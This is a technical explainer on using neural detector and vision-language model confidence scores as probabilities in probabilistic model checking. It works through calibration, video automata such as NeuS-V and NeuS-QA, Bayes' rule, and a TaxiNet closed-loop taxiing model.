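# Can detector confidence scores serve as probabilities in probabilistic model checking?

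## What do a confidence score and a model checker's probability each mean?

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to meet a stated requirement. An engineer describes the system as a set of possible situations with probabilities of moving from one to another, and writes the requirement in a formal language. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that the system meets the requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to 1980s algorithms for checking randomised programs. Engineers have since applied it to the Bluetooth protocol, airbags and pacemakers, and more recently to robots and autonomous vehicles.

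Many of these newer systems use neural networks for perception, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues count such learned components among the challenges the field now faces. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each output. The model checker also needs numbers between 0 and 1, either the probability that a pedestrian is present or the probability that the car's detector reports one. Several frameworks therefore use the score as a probability in the model. Whether this is justified depends on what each number means.

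### States, propositions and transitions

The smallest unit in such a model is the atomic proposition, a basic statement that is either true or false, such as "a pedestrian is present". A state is one possible configuration of the system at one moment, and its label lists the atomic propositions that are true in it. The pedestrian is therefore either present or absent in any given state, and the only uncertainty is about which state comes next.

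The simplest model of this kind is the Markov chain. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, define it by a set of states, an initial state, the labels, and a table of transition probabilities. The entry P(s, s′) is the probability that a system now in state s moves next to state s′, and for each s these entries add up to 1. The next state depends only on the current one, so the route by which the system arrived makes no difference. The probability that a run begins with a particular sequence of states is the product of the transitions along it:

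$$P(s_0 s_1 \dots s_n) = P(s_0,s_1)\cdot P(s_1,s_2)\cdots P(s_{n-1},s_n)$$

A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. The actions can stand for a controller's decisions, but Forejt and colleagues also use them for an environment whose behaviour is unknown and for parts of a system that the modeller has left unspecified. The model can therefore represent ignorance without assigning probabilities to what is unknown. A rule that picks an action in every situation, usually called a policy, removes the choices and leaves an ordinary Markov chain.

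Requirements concern whole runs of the system, so they need words for time. Three operators do most of the work, and PRISM's *The P operator*, a page in the manual of one of the most widely used model checkers, defines them as follows:

| Operator | Written | True of a run when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | G a | a is true in every state | the car never touches a pedestrian |
| Eventually | F a | a is true in at least one state | the car reaches its destination |
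| Until | a U b | b becomes true at some point, and a is true in every state before that | the car stands still until the crossing is clear |

An operator can have a bound on the number of steps, so F<=4 a means that a becomes true within four steps. "Always" can be expressed using "eventually" and negation, since a run always avoids error exactly when it does not eventually reach error. Each formula is either true or false of a single run. The checker adds up the probabilities of all the runs that satisfy the formula, and the total is the satisfaction probability.

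Users of PRISM, or of the similar tool Storm, ask for this total with a query such as P=? [ F "error" ]. According to PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics*, the result is the probability of reaching a state labelled "error" from the model's initial state. Replacing P=? with P>0.5 makes this a yes-or-no question. If the model contains choices, different policies give different probabilities. According to Storm's documentation page *Properties*, the user must then ask for the minimum (Pmin=?) or the maximum (Pmax=?).

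### A three-state chain by hand

Forejt and colleagues give a chain small enough to work through by hand. It can represent a system that prepares an attempt at some task (state s0), makes the attempt (s1), and either succeeds (s2) or goes back to prepare another. Only s2 has the label "succ".

| From | to s0 | to s1 | to s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| s1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| s2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

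For the query P=? [ F<=4 "succ" ], the model checker computes the probability of success within four steps. A run can succeed within four steps in two ways. It can succeed at the first attempt, along s0, s1, s2, with probability 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Or it can fail once and succeed at the second attempt, along s0, s1, s0, s1, s2, with probability 1 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.21. No run does both, so the satisfaction probability is the sum, 0.51.

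Without the limit of four steps there are infinitely many ways to succeed, one for each possible number of failures beforehand, and their probabilities form a geometric series:

$$0.3 + 0.7\cdot 0.3 + 0.7^2\cdot 0.3 + \dots = \frac{0.3}{1-0.7} = 1$$

The system succeeds eventually with probability 1. A model checker usually finds such probabilities by solving equations instead of listing runs. Let x0 and x1 be the probabilities of eventual success from s0 and s1. Then x0 = x1, because s0 always leads to s1, and x1 = 0.7·x0 + 0.3. The only solution is x0 = x1 = 1. The same approach works for much larger models. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a children's board game, which has around 22,500 states in its full version.

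When a model includes choices, the probability of success can depend on the policy for making them, so a model checker computes a minimum and a maximum. In a second example from Forejt and colleagues, the system at s1 can use either the safe procedure, with the same 0.3 and 0.7 as before, or a risky one that succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in failure. After a failure, it can reset or stop for good. A policy that always uses the safe procedure eventually succeeds with probability 1, the maximum. The minimum is 0.5, from using the risky procedure at the first attempt and stopping if it fails.

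All these calculations take the 0.3 as given. Volk and colleagues can easily justify their inputs for the board game because, with four kinds of fruit, the die has six equally likely outcomes, so each gets one sixth. A car that brakes for obstacles has no such symmetry. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the model of such a car into two parts. The first covers the controller and the car's motion, which engineers can usually derive from known equations. The second covers the camera and the detector, whose behaviour depends on factors such as the weather and the inner workings of a large network. Modellers typically describe this second part with probabilities that somebody has to supply.

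### What a detector puts out

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of detections. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger et al., 2020) describes each detection as a class label (such as "pedestrian"), a confidence score, and a box defined by its centre, width and height.

The score starts out as a logit, a raw number that can be anything from very negative to very positive. One of two functions then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid treats each class separately, while the softmax makes the classes compete, so that their scores add up to 1. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, with z for a logit and K for the number of classes, the softmax gives class k a score of

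$$\sigma_{\text{SM}}(\mathbf{z})^{(k)} = \frac{e^{z^{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z^{(j)}}}$$

and the sigmoid turns a single logit into

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the logits for pedestrian, cyclist and car are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the sigmoid gives about 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Real detectors trained with different functions would learn different logits, but the example shows how much the scores depend on the function. Softmax scores add up to 1 for any logits, even bad ones.

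*YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) drops the softmax from its detector because softmax assumes that each box has exactly one class, whereas labels such as "Woman" and "Person" overlap. The detector also computes a separate "objectness" score for whether the box contains an object at all. DETR instead always produces a fixed number of candidate boxes and has an extra class, "no object", for the surplus ones (*MDETR*, 2021). A score of 0.8 for "pedestrian" can therefore mean somewhat different things in different detectors.

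A detector generates many candidates with low scores, and the user sets a reporting threshold that decides how high a score must be before a box counts. *Grounding DINO* (2023) presents a detector that searches an image for whatever phrases the user types in. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025), a system for grading edited images, uses this detector with a threshold of 0.30 when checking that an object has gone, 0.40 when checking that it has moved, and 0.35 for other tasks. Using 0.30 or 0.40 throughout did not change the ranking of the image editors. The threshold creates a problem for a probabilistic model, because a pedestrian whom the detector misses has no box or score, and the modeller has to decide what number, if any, to use instead.

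Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, have no box scores of this kind. The usual approach is to ask the model whether a proposition is true of the image and look at the probability it assigns to its answer. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a softmax over its vocabulary gives every possible next token a probability. *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) asks for "True" or "False" and multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the response.

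*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of all spellings of "Yes" among the five most likely first tokens, then divides by the total for "Yes" and "No" together. Suppose a model gives 0.45 to "Yes", 0.15 to "yes", 0.20 to "No" and the rest to irrelevant tokens. This method gives 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Using only the probability of the single token "Yes" gives 0.45 for the same model, image and question.

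*Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024) states that confidence estimates for these models "are not well defined". Multiplying token probabilities can badly understate confidence when probability is split among several wordings of one answer, as in the example. The paper's experiments compared products of token probabilities, averages of them, and a follow-up question asking the model whether its answer was correct. The follow-up question worked best for the BLIP models, and the average worked best for LLaVA-1.5. The first-token method can fail altogether for models that reason in writing before they answer. The radiography study had to exclude DeepSeek-R1-7B from its confidence analysis because that model's first token is part of its reasoning.

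### Calibration, the link between the two numbers

Run the same network on the same image in the same way and it will normally return the same score. No chance event takes place inside it that happens 80 per cent of the time when the score is 0.8. The score acquires a meaning in terms of frequency only when somebody collects many outputs and compares them with the truth. Calibration is the property of passing that comparison perfectly:

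$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

In the example Guo and colleagues give, a calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 should get 80 of them right. Classifiers commonly learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the true label. Guo and colleagues note that the expected penalty is smallest exactly when the network's outputs equal the true conditional probabilities, so there is some reason to treat a softmax output as a probability. But a real network trained on a finite set of images may not reach that minimum, so how far real detectors fall short has to be measured.

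Küppers and colleagues count a detection as "correct" in the formula if the class is right and the box overlaps the true box enough, for instance if the area common to both boxes is more than half of the area they cover together. Calibration then means that 90 of 100 detections with a score of 0.9 are correct in this sense. If a pedestrian is in the picture but the box is badly off, the detection counts as an error, even though the atomic proposition "a pedestrian is present" is true. The count leaves out pedestrians for whom the detector produced no box.

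For a yes-or-no proposition, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines calibration more simply as P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X), where X is the input, f(X) the score, and Y is 1 if the proposition is true. The probability on the left is over a particular population of inputs, so calibration is always relative to a population. A score can also be calibrated without distinguishing between inputs. If pedestrians are present in 10 per cent of images, a program that ignores the image and always answers 0.1 is perfectly calibrated on that population.

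### The substitution

In *Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification*, Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2023) adjust an object detector's confidence scores with a function fitted on labelled images, then use the results as transition probabilities in a model built from a video. Sharan and colleagues do much the same with the token probabilities of a vision-language model. In *We'll Fix it in Post*, Choi, Sharan and colleagues (2025) go further and use the resulting satisfaction probability to decide which part of a generated video to redo. Each method uses a number derived from a network's output where Markov chain theory requires the probability of moving to a state.

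In the three-state chain, let s1 now be a moment at which a detector examines the road and s2 the state in which the car has registered the pedestrian, and suppose the 0.3 comes from a confidence score. The checker returns 0.51 as the probability of registering the pedestrian within four steps. If the true frequency at s1 is 0.2, the right answer is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. (Without the time limit, the answer is 1 either way, so some queries are less sensitive to the input than others.) Both calculations are correct. PRISM analyses properties against the mathematical model that the user has built, and it can compute the result to a guaranteed precision, but that precision concerns the arithmetic and is no evidence that 0.3 was the right input.

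## How do existing frameworks turn scores into transition probabilities?

Yang and colleagues developed their method for searching video collections. A user states a rule in ordinary language, such as "never show faces". GPT-4 extracts the noun phrases as atomic propositions and rewrites the rule as a temporal formula, here "always not face". The method then turns each video into a Markov chain with one layer of states per frame, which later papers call a video automaton. Storm computes the probability that the chain satisfies the formula, and the search returns the video if this probability exceeds 0.5.

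### From frames to a Markov chain

The construction goes as follows:

1. Take frames from the video at regular intervals, for instance one per second.
2. Run a detector on each frame to get a confidence score for every proposition.
3. Pass each score through a recalibration map, a function fitted on labelled data that turns raw scores into estimated frequencies.
4. Create one state for every combination of true and false propositions in the frame. With |P| propositions this makes 2^|P| states.
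5. Give each state a probability by multiplying the mapped scores of the propositions that are true in it and one minus the mapped scores of those that are false. Draw a transition with this probability from every state of the previous frame.
6. Run the model checker on the finished chain.

With c for the score of proposition i in frame j, and M for the recalibration map, the probability of moving to state k of frame j is

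$$P_{j,k} = \prod_{i\ \text{true in}\ k} M(c_{j,i}) \prod_{i\ \text{false in}\ k} \bigl(1 - M(c_{j,i})\bigr)$$

Take a video of two frames and ask whether a pedestrian and a cyclist ever appear together. Suppose the detector gives the pedestrian 0.58 and the cyclist 0.54 in the first frame, then 0.60 and 0.56 in the second. The map that Yang and colleagues fitted turns these scores into 0.73 and 0.27, then 0.88 and 0.50. Each frame gets four states:

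| State | Probability in frame 1 | Probability in frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20 | 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.44 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 | 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.44 |
| Cyclist only | 0.27 × 0.27 = 0.07 | 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.20 | 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.06 |

The video fails the query only if the chain misses the top row twice, which has probability 0.80 × 0.56 = 0.45. The satisfaction probability is therefore 0.55, so the video is included in the results.

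This construction treats the frames as independent of one another, and the propositions within each frame as independent too. The probabilities for frame 2 are therefore the same whichever state the chain occupied in frame 1. A Markov chain could instead make a pedestrian who is present now likely to be present a second later.

### The fitted map

For the detector, Yang and colleagues chose Grounded-SAM, which combines Grounding DINO with a model that outlines objects. They ran it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving it the complete list of labels for each image and recording the label it chose and the score. They then grouped the answers by score, worked out what share of each group was correct, and approximated these shares with a logistic curve:

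$$M(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-50\,(x - 0.56))}$$

| Raw score | Value of the curve | Value in the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.64 | 0.982 | 1 |

The raw scores clearly had to be mapped to probabilities. According to the curve, Grounded-SAM was right only about 5 per cent of the time at a raw score of 0.50, so using the raw score in the model would have overstated the frequency tenfold. But the curve is so steep near its middle that a change of 0.01 in the score changes the probability by about 0.12. If all four scores in the two-frame example were 0.01 lower, the satisfaction probability would drop from 0.55 to 0.39 and the video would disappear from the results. A small error in the position of the curve would have the same effect.

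To apply the curve from photographs to videos, Yang and colleagues assume that the model "performs consistently on data outside its training dataset". They then treat accuracy on the validation images as the probability that a detection in a real video is correct. Whether such a curve still holds on different data can be measured, and has been for other detectors.

Even if the assumption holds, "correct" means different things in the two settings. On ImageNet, an answer was correct if it matched the photograph's label. In a video, "a pedestrian is present" is true if a pedestrian is anywhere in the frame. If a detector names a real object in the background of a photograph labelled for something else, it is wrong by the first standard but right by the second. The curve therefore estimates how often the detector's answer matches the label, but the automaton uses that estimate as the probability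 that the object is present.

### Rounding to zero and one

The number of states doubles with each added proposition, so Yang and colleagues simplify the automaton. They round scores of 0.64 and above to 1 and scores of 0.38 and below to 0, then drop any state with probability 0. They chose these cut-offs because accuracy on ImageNet was consistently one above 0.64 and zero below 0.38. For an eight-frame driving clip in which the detector judges four propositions, the full construction would need 128 states, while the simplified automaton has 11. In five of the eight frames only one state remains, leaving no uncertainty about those frames in the model.

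The upper cut-off can change the result a lot. Suppose a pedestrian must be present in all 30 frames of a clip, and every frame scores 0.64. The curve gives 0.982 per frame, or about 0.58 for the whole clip (0.982^30). The automaton uses 1 per frame, so Storm returns 1. The gap narrows quickly as scores rise. At 0.70, the curve gives 0.9991 per frame and 0.97 for the clip. Rounding down at the lower cut-off of 0.38 makes much less difference, since 30 frames at 0.0001 add up to less than half a per cent.

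Rounding may well be closer than 0.58 to what happened on ImageNet, because the curve only approximates the data, and the data showed no errors above 0.64. But a run of correct detections cannot establish an error rate of zero. A detector that errs 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 300 detections, and only a 74 per cent chance of making none in 30. Setting a transition probability to 1 removes the remaining doubt about the error rate from the model, and no later calculation can recover it.

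If a pedestrian's score is at or below the lower cut-off of 0.38, the automaton treats the pedestrian as certainly absent. A pedestrian for whom the detector produced no box presumably gets the same zero. Assigning zero to missed objects is risky, and the curve does not reveal the problem. Under the rule "never show faces", every missed face counts in the video's favour, and a detector that misses all of them produces a satisfaction probability of exactly 1.

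Yang and colleagues checked this rule on introductory videos from colleges. The satisfaction probabilities for three of the videos were 0.007, 1 and 0. In each automaton, only the path with no face in any frame satisfies the rule, so the satisfaction probability is the product of the "no face" probabilities. Under the cut-offs, a single uncertain frame cannot reduce that product below 0.018, so the 0.007 must come from at least two uncertain frames.

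### What a search test can show

Yang and colleagues tested the whole method on two human-annotated datasets. They checked the short clips of people in HMDB-51 against privacy rules such as never revealing gender. They grouped the 93,000 driving images in nuScenes into ten-frame clips and checked these against rules such as "if there is a bicycle, there is a human". Precision is the share of returned videos that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of all rule-satisfying videos that the search returns.

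| | HMDB-51 | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Precision with a threshold of 0.5 | about 90% | about 95% |
| Recall with a threshold of 0.5 | over 80% | over 80% |
| Correct verdicts when the satisfaction probability is near 0 or 1 | over 95% | over 95% |
| Correct verdicts when it is near 0.5 | under 40% | under 50% |

These are good results for a search tool, especially since the recalibration map came from still photographs of other subjects. They are much weaker evidence that the satisfaction probability is right. Suppose the checker gives 0.99 to 200 videos, and 180 of them satisfy the rule. Precision is 90 per cent, which is good enough for searching an archive. But a probability of 0.99 implies that about 1 per cent of the videos violate the rule, and in fact 10 per cent do. Precision and recall would be the same if the checker had given those 200 videos 0.60, because with a threshold of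 0.5 they depend only on which side of the threshold each video falls.

The frameworks in the last two rows of the table come closer to testing the probability. Yang and colleagues tested the calibration of the model checker's output by dividing the satisfaction probabilities into 20 equal intervals and computing precision within each. They acknowledge "small gaps" between their results and the ideal, and expect better vision-language models to close them.

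When the satisfaction probability is near 0.5, a calibrated method should give correct verdicts about half the time, because about half of those videos should satisfy the rule. The nuScenes figure is compatible with that. The HMDB-51 figure is at least ten percentage points too low, although few videos fall in this range and chance may explain part of the gap. Most videos have satisfaction probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the test is too coarse in those ranges to help with safety. The top interval runs from 0.95 to 1, so accuracy above 95 per cent is compatible with a violation rate of either 4 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and it can't show that failures are rarer than one in a thousand.

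The results cluster near 0 and 1 partly because of the method. The steep curve and the cut-offs push individual scores towards 0 and 1, and multiplying over many frames pushes the probability of an "always" formula further towards 0 and that of an "eventually" formula further towards 1. A satisfaction probability of 0.999 may therefore reflect the length of the video as much as the strength of the evidence.

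### Later systems with the same automaton

Five later systems keep the layered chain and the multiplication of scores. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024) presents NSVS-TL, which searches long videos for scenes. NeuS-V (Sharan and colleagues) grades the output of text-to-video models, and NeuS-E (Choi and colleagues) uses those grades to improve it. *NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) applies the automaton to questions about long videos, and *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes that faster. All five come from overlapping teams at the University of Texas at Austin, the last together with Case Western Reserve University, so the method and its tests come from the same group of researchers.

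| System | What the calibration steps adjust | Data behind them | Use of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSVS-TL, Choi and colleagues | Detector scores, with a logistic map and cut-offs for each detector | Labelled detections; the method section names no dataset | Finding scenes |
| NeuS-V, Sharan and colleagues | Token probabilities, with a threshold; then the satisfaction probability, by rank | 40,000 image-caption pairs from COCO Captions; a sample of generated videos | Scoring text-to-video models |
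| NeuS-E, Choi and colleagues | As in NeuS-V | As in NeuS-V | Choosing which part of a generated video to redo |
| NeuS-QA, Shah and colleagues | "Yes" and "No" logits; then the satisfaction probability, with a sigmoid | A held-out validation set; none for the sigmoid | Choosing the segment from which a model answers a question |
| RT-NeuS, Liang and colleagues | No new step; remaining settings follow NeuS-QA | As in NeuS-QA | The same, with less computation |

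### Changes to the scores that go in

NSVS-TL stays closest to the original. Its main addition is a filter that admits a frame to the automaton only if the detector finds relevant propositions in it and the frame does not contradict the formula. When the automaton satisfies the formula, NSVS-TL adds its frames to the results and starts a new automaton. This makes sense for finding five minutes in a three-hour film, but it means that "always" covers only the frames that passed the filter, and the rest of the video does not affect the probability.

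Choi and colleagues' sample automaton for a school zone shows the effect. The next frame contains only children with probability 0.62, only the school sign with probability 0.24, and both with probability 0.14. These add up to 1, so the model excludes a frame with neither before the calculation starts. Simply multiplying two uncertain scores would leave some probability for that fourth case.

NSVS-TL's performance also depends heavily on the detector. On Waymo driving videos, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for "A until B" formulas was 0.83 with Mask R-CNN and 0.20 with the smallest version of YOLOv8. The logic was identical, and the method gives each detector its own recalibration map. Such a map can correct scores that are systematically too high or too low, but it cannot recover information that a weak detector missed in the image.

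NeuS-V replaces the object detector with a vision-language model, which can judge propositions that go beyond naming an object, such as "the cyclist signals a turn". Sharan and colleagues show the model three frames at a time and use the product of its token probabilities as the score. This score measures confidence in whichever answer the model produced, so an implementation has to convert a confident "No" into a low score before multiplying the scores of different propositions. The transition probabilities then follow the same rule as before. In one frame of their running example, "cyclist turns" scores 0.8, "cyclist avoids obstacle" scores 0.9, and the other three propositions contribute factors of 1, so the transition probability is 0.72.

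Sharan and colleagues use "calibration" to mean choosing a score threshold, not fitting a recalibration map. They took image-caption pairs from COCO Captions as positive examples, made negative ones by pairing images with captions of other images, and looked for the threshold that best separated the two. Such a threshold does not make the scores match observed frequencies. The negative examples are also probably easy, since a random caption usually describes a different scene, while a generated video often shows the requested cyclist doing the wrong thing. They report that one of the models they tried, LLaMA-3.2, remained overconfident despite attempts at calibration.

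The choice of input also affected the scores. Using one frame at a time instead of three raised the average NeuS-V score from 0.614 to 0.859 for videos from the generator Gen-3, and from 0.461 to 0.715 for CogVideoX-5B. The ranking of the four generators stayed nearly the same, with only the bottom two changing places, which is reassuring for comparing generators. Reading any of these scores as a probability is a problem, though, because the same videos received different scores.

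RT-NeuS, more than the other frameworks, fills its automaton with numbers that no detector produced for the frame in question. Asking a vision-language model about every proposition in every stretch of a long video is slow, so Liang and colleagues first compare frames with the propositions using CLIP, a faster model that measures how similar an image is to a text. Frames with a similarity below 0.21 get zero for every proposition unless they are close to a frame that passed. Any remaining frame that looks nearly the same as an earlier one can inherit its scores. The average number of stretches that the vision-language model examined fell from 268 to 56. On hour-long videos, the CLIP filter kept 26 per cent of frames, and the rest entered the automaton as zeros.

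Liang and colleagues write that their system preserves formal guarantees, which is true of the model checker's arithmetic. But a zero in the automaton means that the proposition is certainly false, and in this system it often means only that a lightweight filter discarded the frame. They set the filter cautiously because a discarded frame cannot be recovered. For the requirement "A never happens", every discarded frame contributes a factor of exactly 1, so missing an occurrence of A raises the computed probability that the video meets the requirement.

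### Changes to the number that comes out

Three of the later systems also process the satisfaction probability itself. In NeuS-V, Sharan and colleagues convert it into a rank by comparing it with the satisfaction probabilities of a wide sample of generated videos. If a video's satisfaction probability is 0.05 and 80 per cent of the sample lies below that, its score becomes 0.80. They do this separately for four formulas, which check whether the objects exist, whether their positions are right, whether they do what the prompt describes, and whether the video as a whole is consistent with the prompt. The final score is the average of the four.

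Ranks work well for comparing generators. On MSR-VTT, a set of real videos with captions, scores averaged 0.82 for matching captions and 0.30 for mismatched ones. Sharan and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings. But in the example, the model checker calculated a 5 per cent chance that the video follows its prompt, so the score of 0.80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance.

In NeuS-E, Choi and colleagues use the automaton to find out what went wrong in a generated video. They set the score of one proposition to 1 throughout the video, recompute the satisfaction probability, and repeat this for each proposition. The weakest proposition is the one whose change increases the probability most. A similar search over frames finds where to cut the video, and the generator then produces a new continuation. The process repeats until the NeuS-V score exceeds 0.7 or it has run as many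 times as there are propositions.

This procedure can work even when the scores are quite far off. Suppose a person should sit and then stand, with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, so that the satisfaction probability is 0.18. Setting "sits" to 1 raises it to 0.2, and setting "stands" to 1 raises it to 0.9, so "stands" is the weakest. If the correct values were 0.7 and 0.4, "stands" would still be the weakest, because only the order matters here. The repairs also seem to work. The average NeuS-V score for the generator Pika-2.2 rose from 0.577 to 0.811, compared with 0.612 for generating the video step by step without the diagnosis. Since NeuS-V also guides the repairs, the more convincing evidence is from T2VCompBench, an independent benchmark, on which the average rose from 0.394 to 0.505.

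In NeuS-QA, the satisfaction probability c passes through a second sigmoid:

$$\hat F(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (c - \tau)}}$$

Shah and colleagues describe the result as calibrated, but their description of this step does not mention fitting the threshold τ or the steepness γ to observed outcomes. With τ = 0.5 and γ = 20, for example, a satisfaction probability of 0.6 becomes 0.88 whether or not 88 per cent of such segments contain the right events. The function increases with c, so it keeps the segments in the same order, and it sharpens the division between high and low values, which is enough for selecting a segment.

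A vision-language model then answers the question from the selected segment. On the temporal questions of LongVideoBench, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49.56 to 58.33 per cent. When Shah and colleagues removed the logic and asked a vision-language model which segments were relevant, accuracy was 40.09 per cent, so the automaton helps. They say its main weakness is that a single missed detection can make the whole formula fail, most often when the event is brief, subtle or partly hidden.

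Question-answering accuracy only indirectly measures whether the automaton found the right events. In one comparison using the same answering model, 59 per cent of answers were correct with segments from NeuS-QA and 52 per cent with segments marked by human annotators. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to useful context before and after the event. If so, a segment that includes more than the formula describes can lead to more accurate answers than one that matches the formula exactly.

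The tests of RT-NeuS more clearly separate the effect of the scores from the effect of frame selection. Filling in scores with the CLIP filter and inherited values reduced accuracy slightly, from 61.19 to 60.18 per cent. Liang and colleagues then cut the uneventful stretches out of the segment that the model checker had found and passed on only the remaining frames, which raised accuracy to 67.10 per cent. This did not change the scores in the automaton, so none of the gain came from better probabilities.

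## Does the model need the chance that the world is so, or the chance that the detector says so?

A video automaton models an existing recording. Only the recording's content is uncertain, so the automaton needs the probability that a pedestrian is present given the image. In a model of a car in traffic, each state already specifies whether a pedestrian is on the road. The detector's response is still uncertain, so the model needs the probability that the detector reports a pedestrian when one is there.

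A confidence score estimates P(state | image), the probability that the world is in a given state given the image. A closed-loop model, in which the detector's reports steer the vehicle and the vehicle's position affects the next image, needs P(report | state), the probability that the detector gives a particular report in a given state. These two probabilities can differ greatly even if the detector is perfectly calibrated.

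### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Suppose a detector reports 90 per cent of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of images without one. If 500 of 1,000 images contain a pedestrian, it produces 450 correct reports and 25 false ones, so 95 per cent of its reports are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 images contain a pedestrian, it produces 9 correct reports and about 50 false ones, so 15 per cent are right. The share of correct reports falls because the base rate is lower, while P(report | state) is the same in both cases.

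Bayes' rule gives the general relationship. The probability that the state is s and the report is r equals both P(s | r)·P(r) and P(r | s)·P(s). Setting these equal and dividing by P(r) gives

$$P(s \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(r \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

where P(s) is the base rate of state s and the sum runs over all possible states.

A calibrated score still depends on the base rate. If the scores for a yes-or-no proposition are calibrated on some population, their average over all images that lead to a report equals the share of those reports that are correct in that population. Recalibration can therefore make a score a better estimate of P(state | image), but it cannot turn the score into P(report | state).

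### The TaxiNet confusion matrix

TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates a plane's position and heading on a taxiway from a camera image. Boeing uses it in an experimental system that keeps planes near the centre line. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built a Markov chain of this system using a confusion matrix, a table counting how often the network reported each true state as each possible state. Their 11,108 test images gave these counts for the heading:

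| True heading | Reported 0 (straight) | Reported 1 (left) | Reported 2 (right) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight) | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| 1 (left) | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| 2 (right) | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing a count by its row total gives P(report | state). For a plane pointing straight ahead, the probability of a correct report is 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. Dividing by the column total gives P(state | report). When the network reports a straight plane, the probability that it is right is 4,748 / 5,583 = 0.85. This figure depends on how common straight planes are, and 63 per cent of the test images show one. If the three headings were equally common, Bayes' rule would give 0.675 / (0.675 + 0.043 + 0.377) = 0.62.

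| Heading | P(correct report, given the true heading) | P(report is true), test set | P(report is true), headings equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Left | 0.957 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Right | 0.516 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Using the wrong column can make the system look better or worse than it is. The network misreads 48 per cent of planes pointing right, but a modeller who took the 0.87 as its reliability would put the error rate at 13 per cent. For planes pointing left, the same mistake would give an error rate of 54 per cent when the actual rate is 4 per cent.

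A closed-loop model also has no fixed base rate to put into Bayes' rule. How often the plane points right depends on how the controller has steered it, and therefore on the network's earlier errors. The model checker computes these frequencies from the chain. Estimating P(state | report) from the test set would bring in the test set's base rates, which may contradict them.

### From the matrix to a closed loop

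Modelling every image the camera might take would be hopeless, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a single table of probabilities:

$$\alpha(s, s_{\text{est}}) = \Pr_{\text{img} \sim c(s)}\bigl[\,p(\text{img}) = s_{\text{est}}\,\bigr]$$

c(s) is the distribution of images that the camera takes when the plane is in state s, and p(img) is the network's estimate from one image. The rows of the confusion matrix provide the probabilities. Computing them requires only labelled images and the network's outputs, and the size of the model being checked does not depend on the number of parameters in the network.

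The PRISM model has five positions (centre, and two on each side) and three headings. In each step it draws an estimated position and an estimated heading from the rows for the true state. Based on these estimates, the controller goes straight, turns left or turns right, and the plane moves by fixed rules. Two queries compute the probability that the plane ever leaves the taxiway, which means being more than 8 metres from the centre line, and the probability that it ever turns more than 35 degrees.

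The risk over the first two moves can be worked out by hand. The plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. With probability 0.61 the controller correctly keeps it going straight, and with probability 0.27 it turns the plane right, usually because the network has classified a straight plane as pointing left. After a right turn, the plane is right of the centre line and pointing right, and another right turn would take it past 35 degrees. The second right turn happens mainly when the network classifies the plane as both centred (probability 0.339) and pointing left (0.107), and the probability of both is 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.036. The risk of turning too far within two moves is therefore about 0.27 × 0.036, or 1 per cent.

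Of the 1,972 planes pointing right, the network reported 211 as pointing left, which gives the 0.107. The reverse probability, that a plane reported as pointing left is pointing right, is 211 / 4,360 = 0.048. Using 0.048 instead of 0.107 would cut the calculated risk by more than half.

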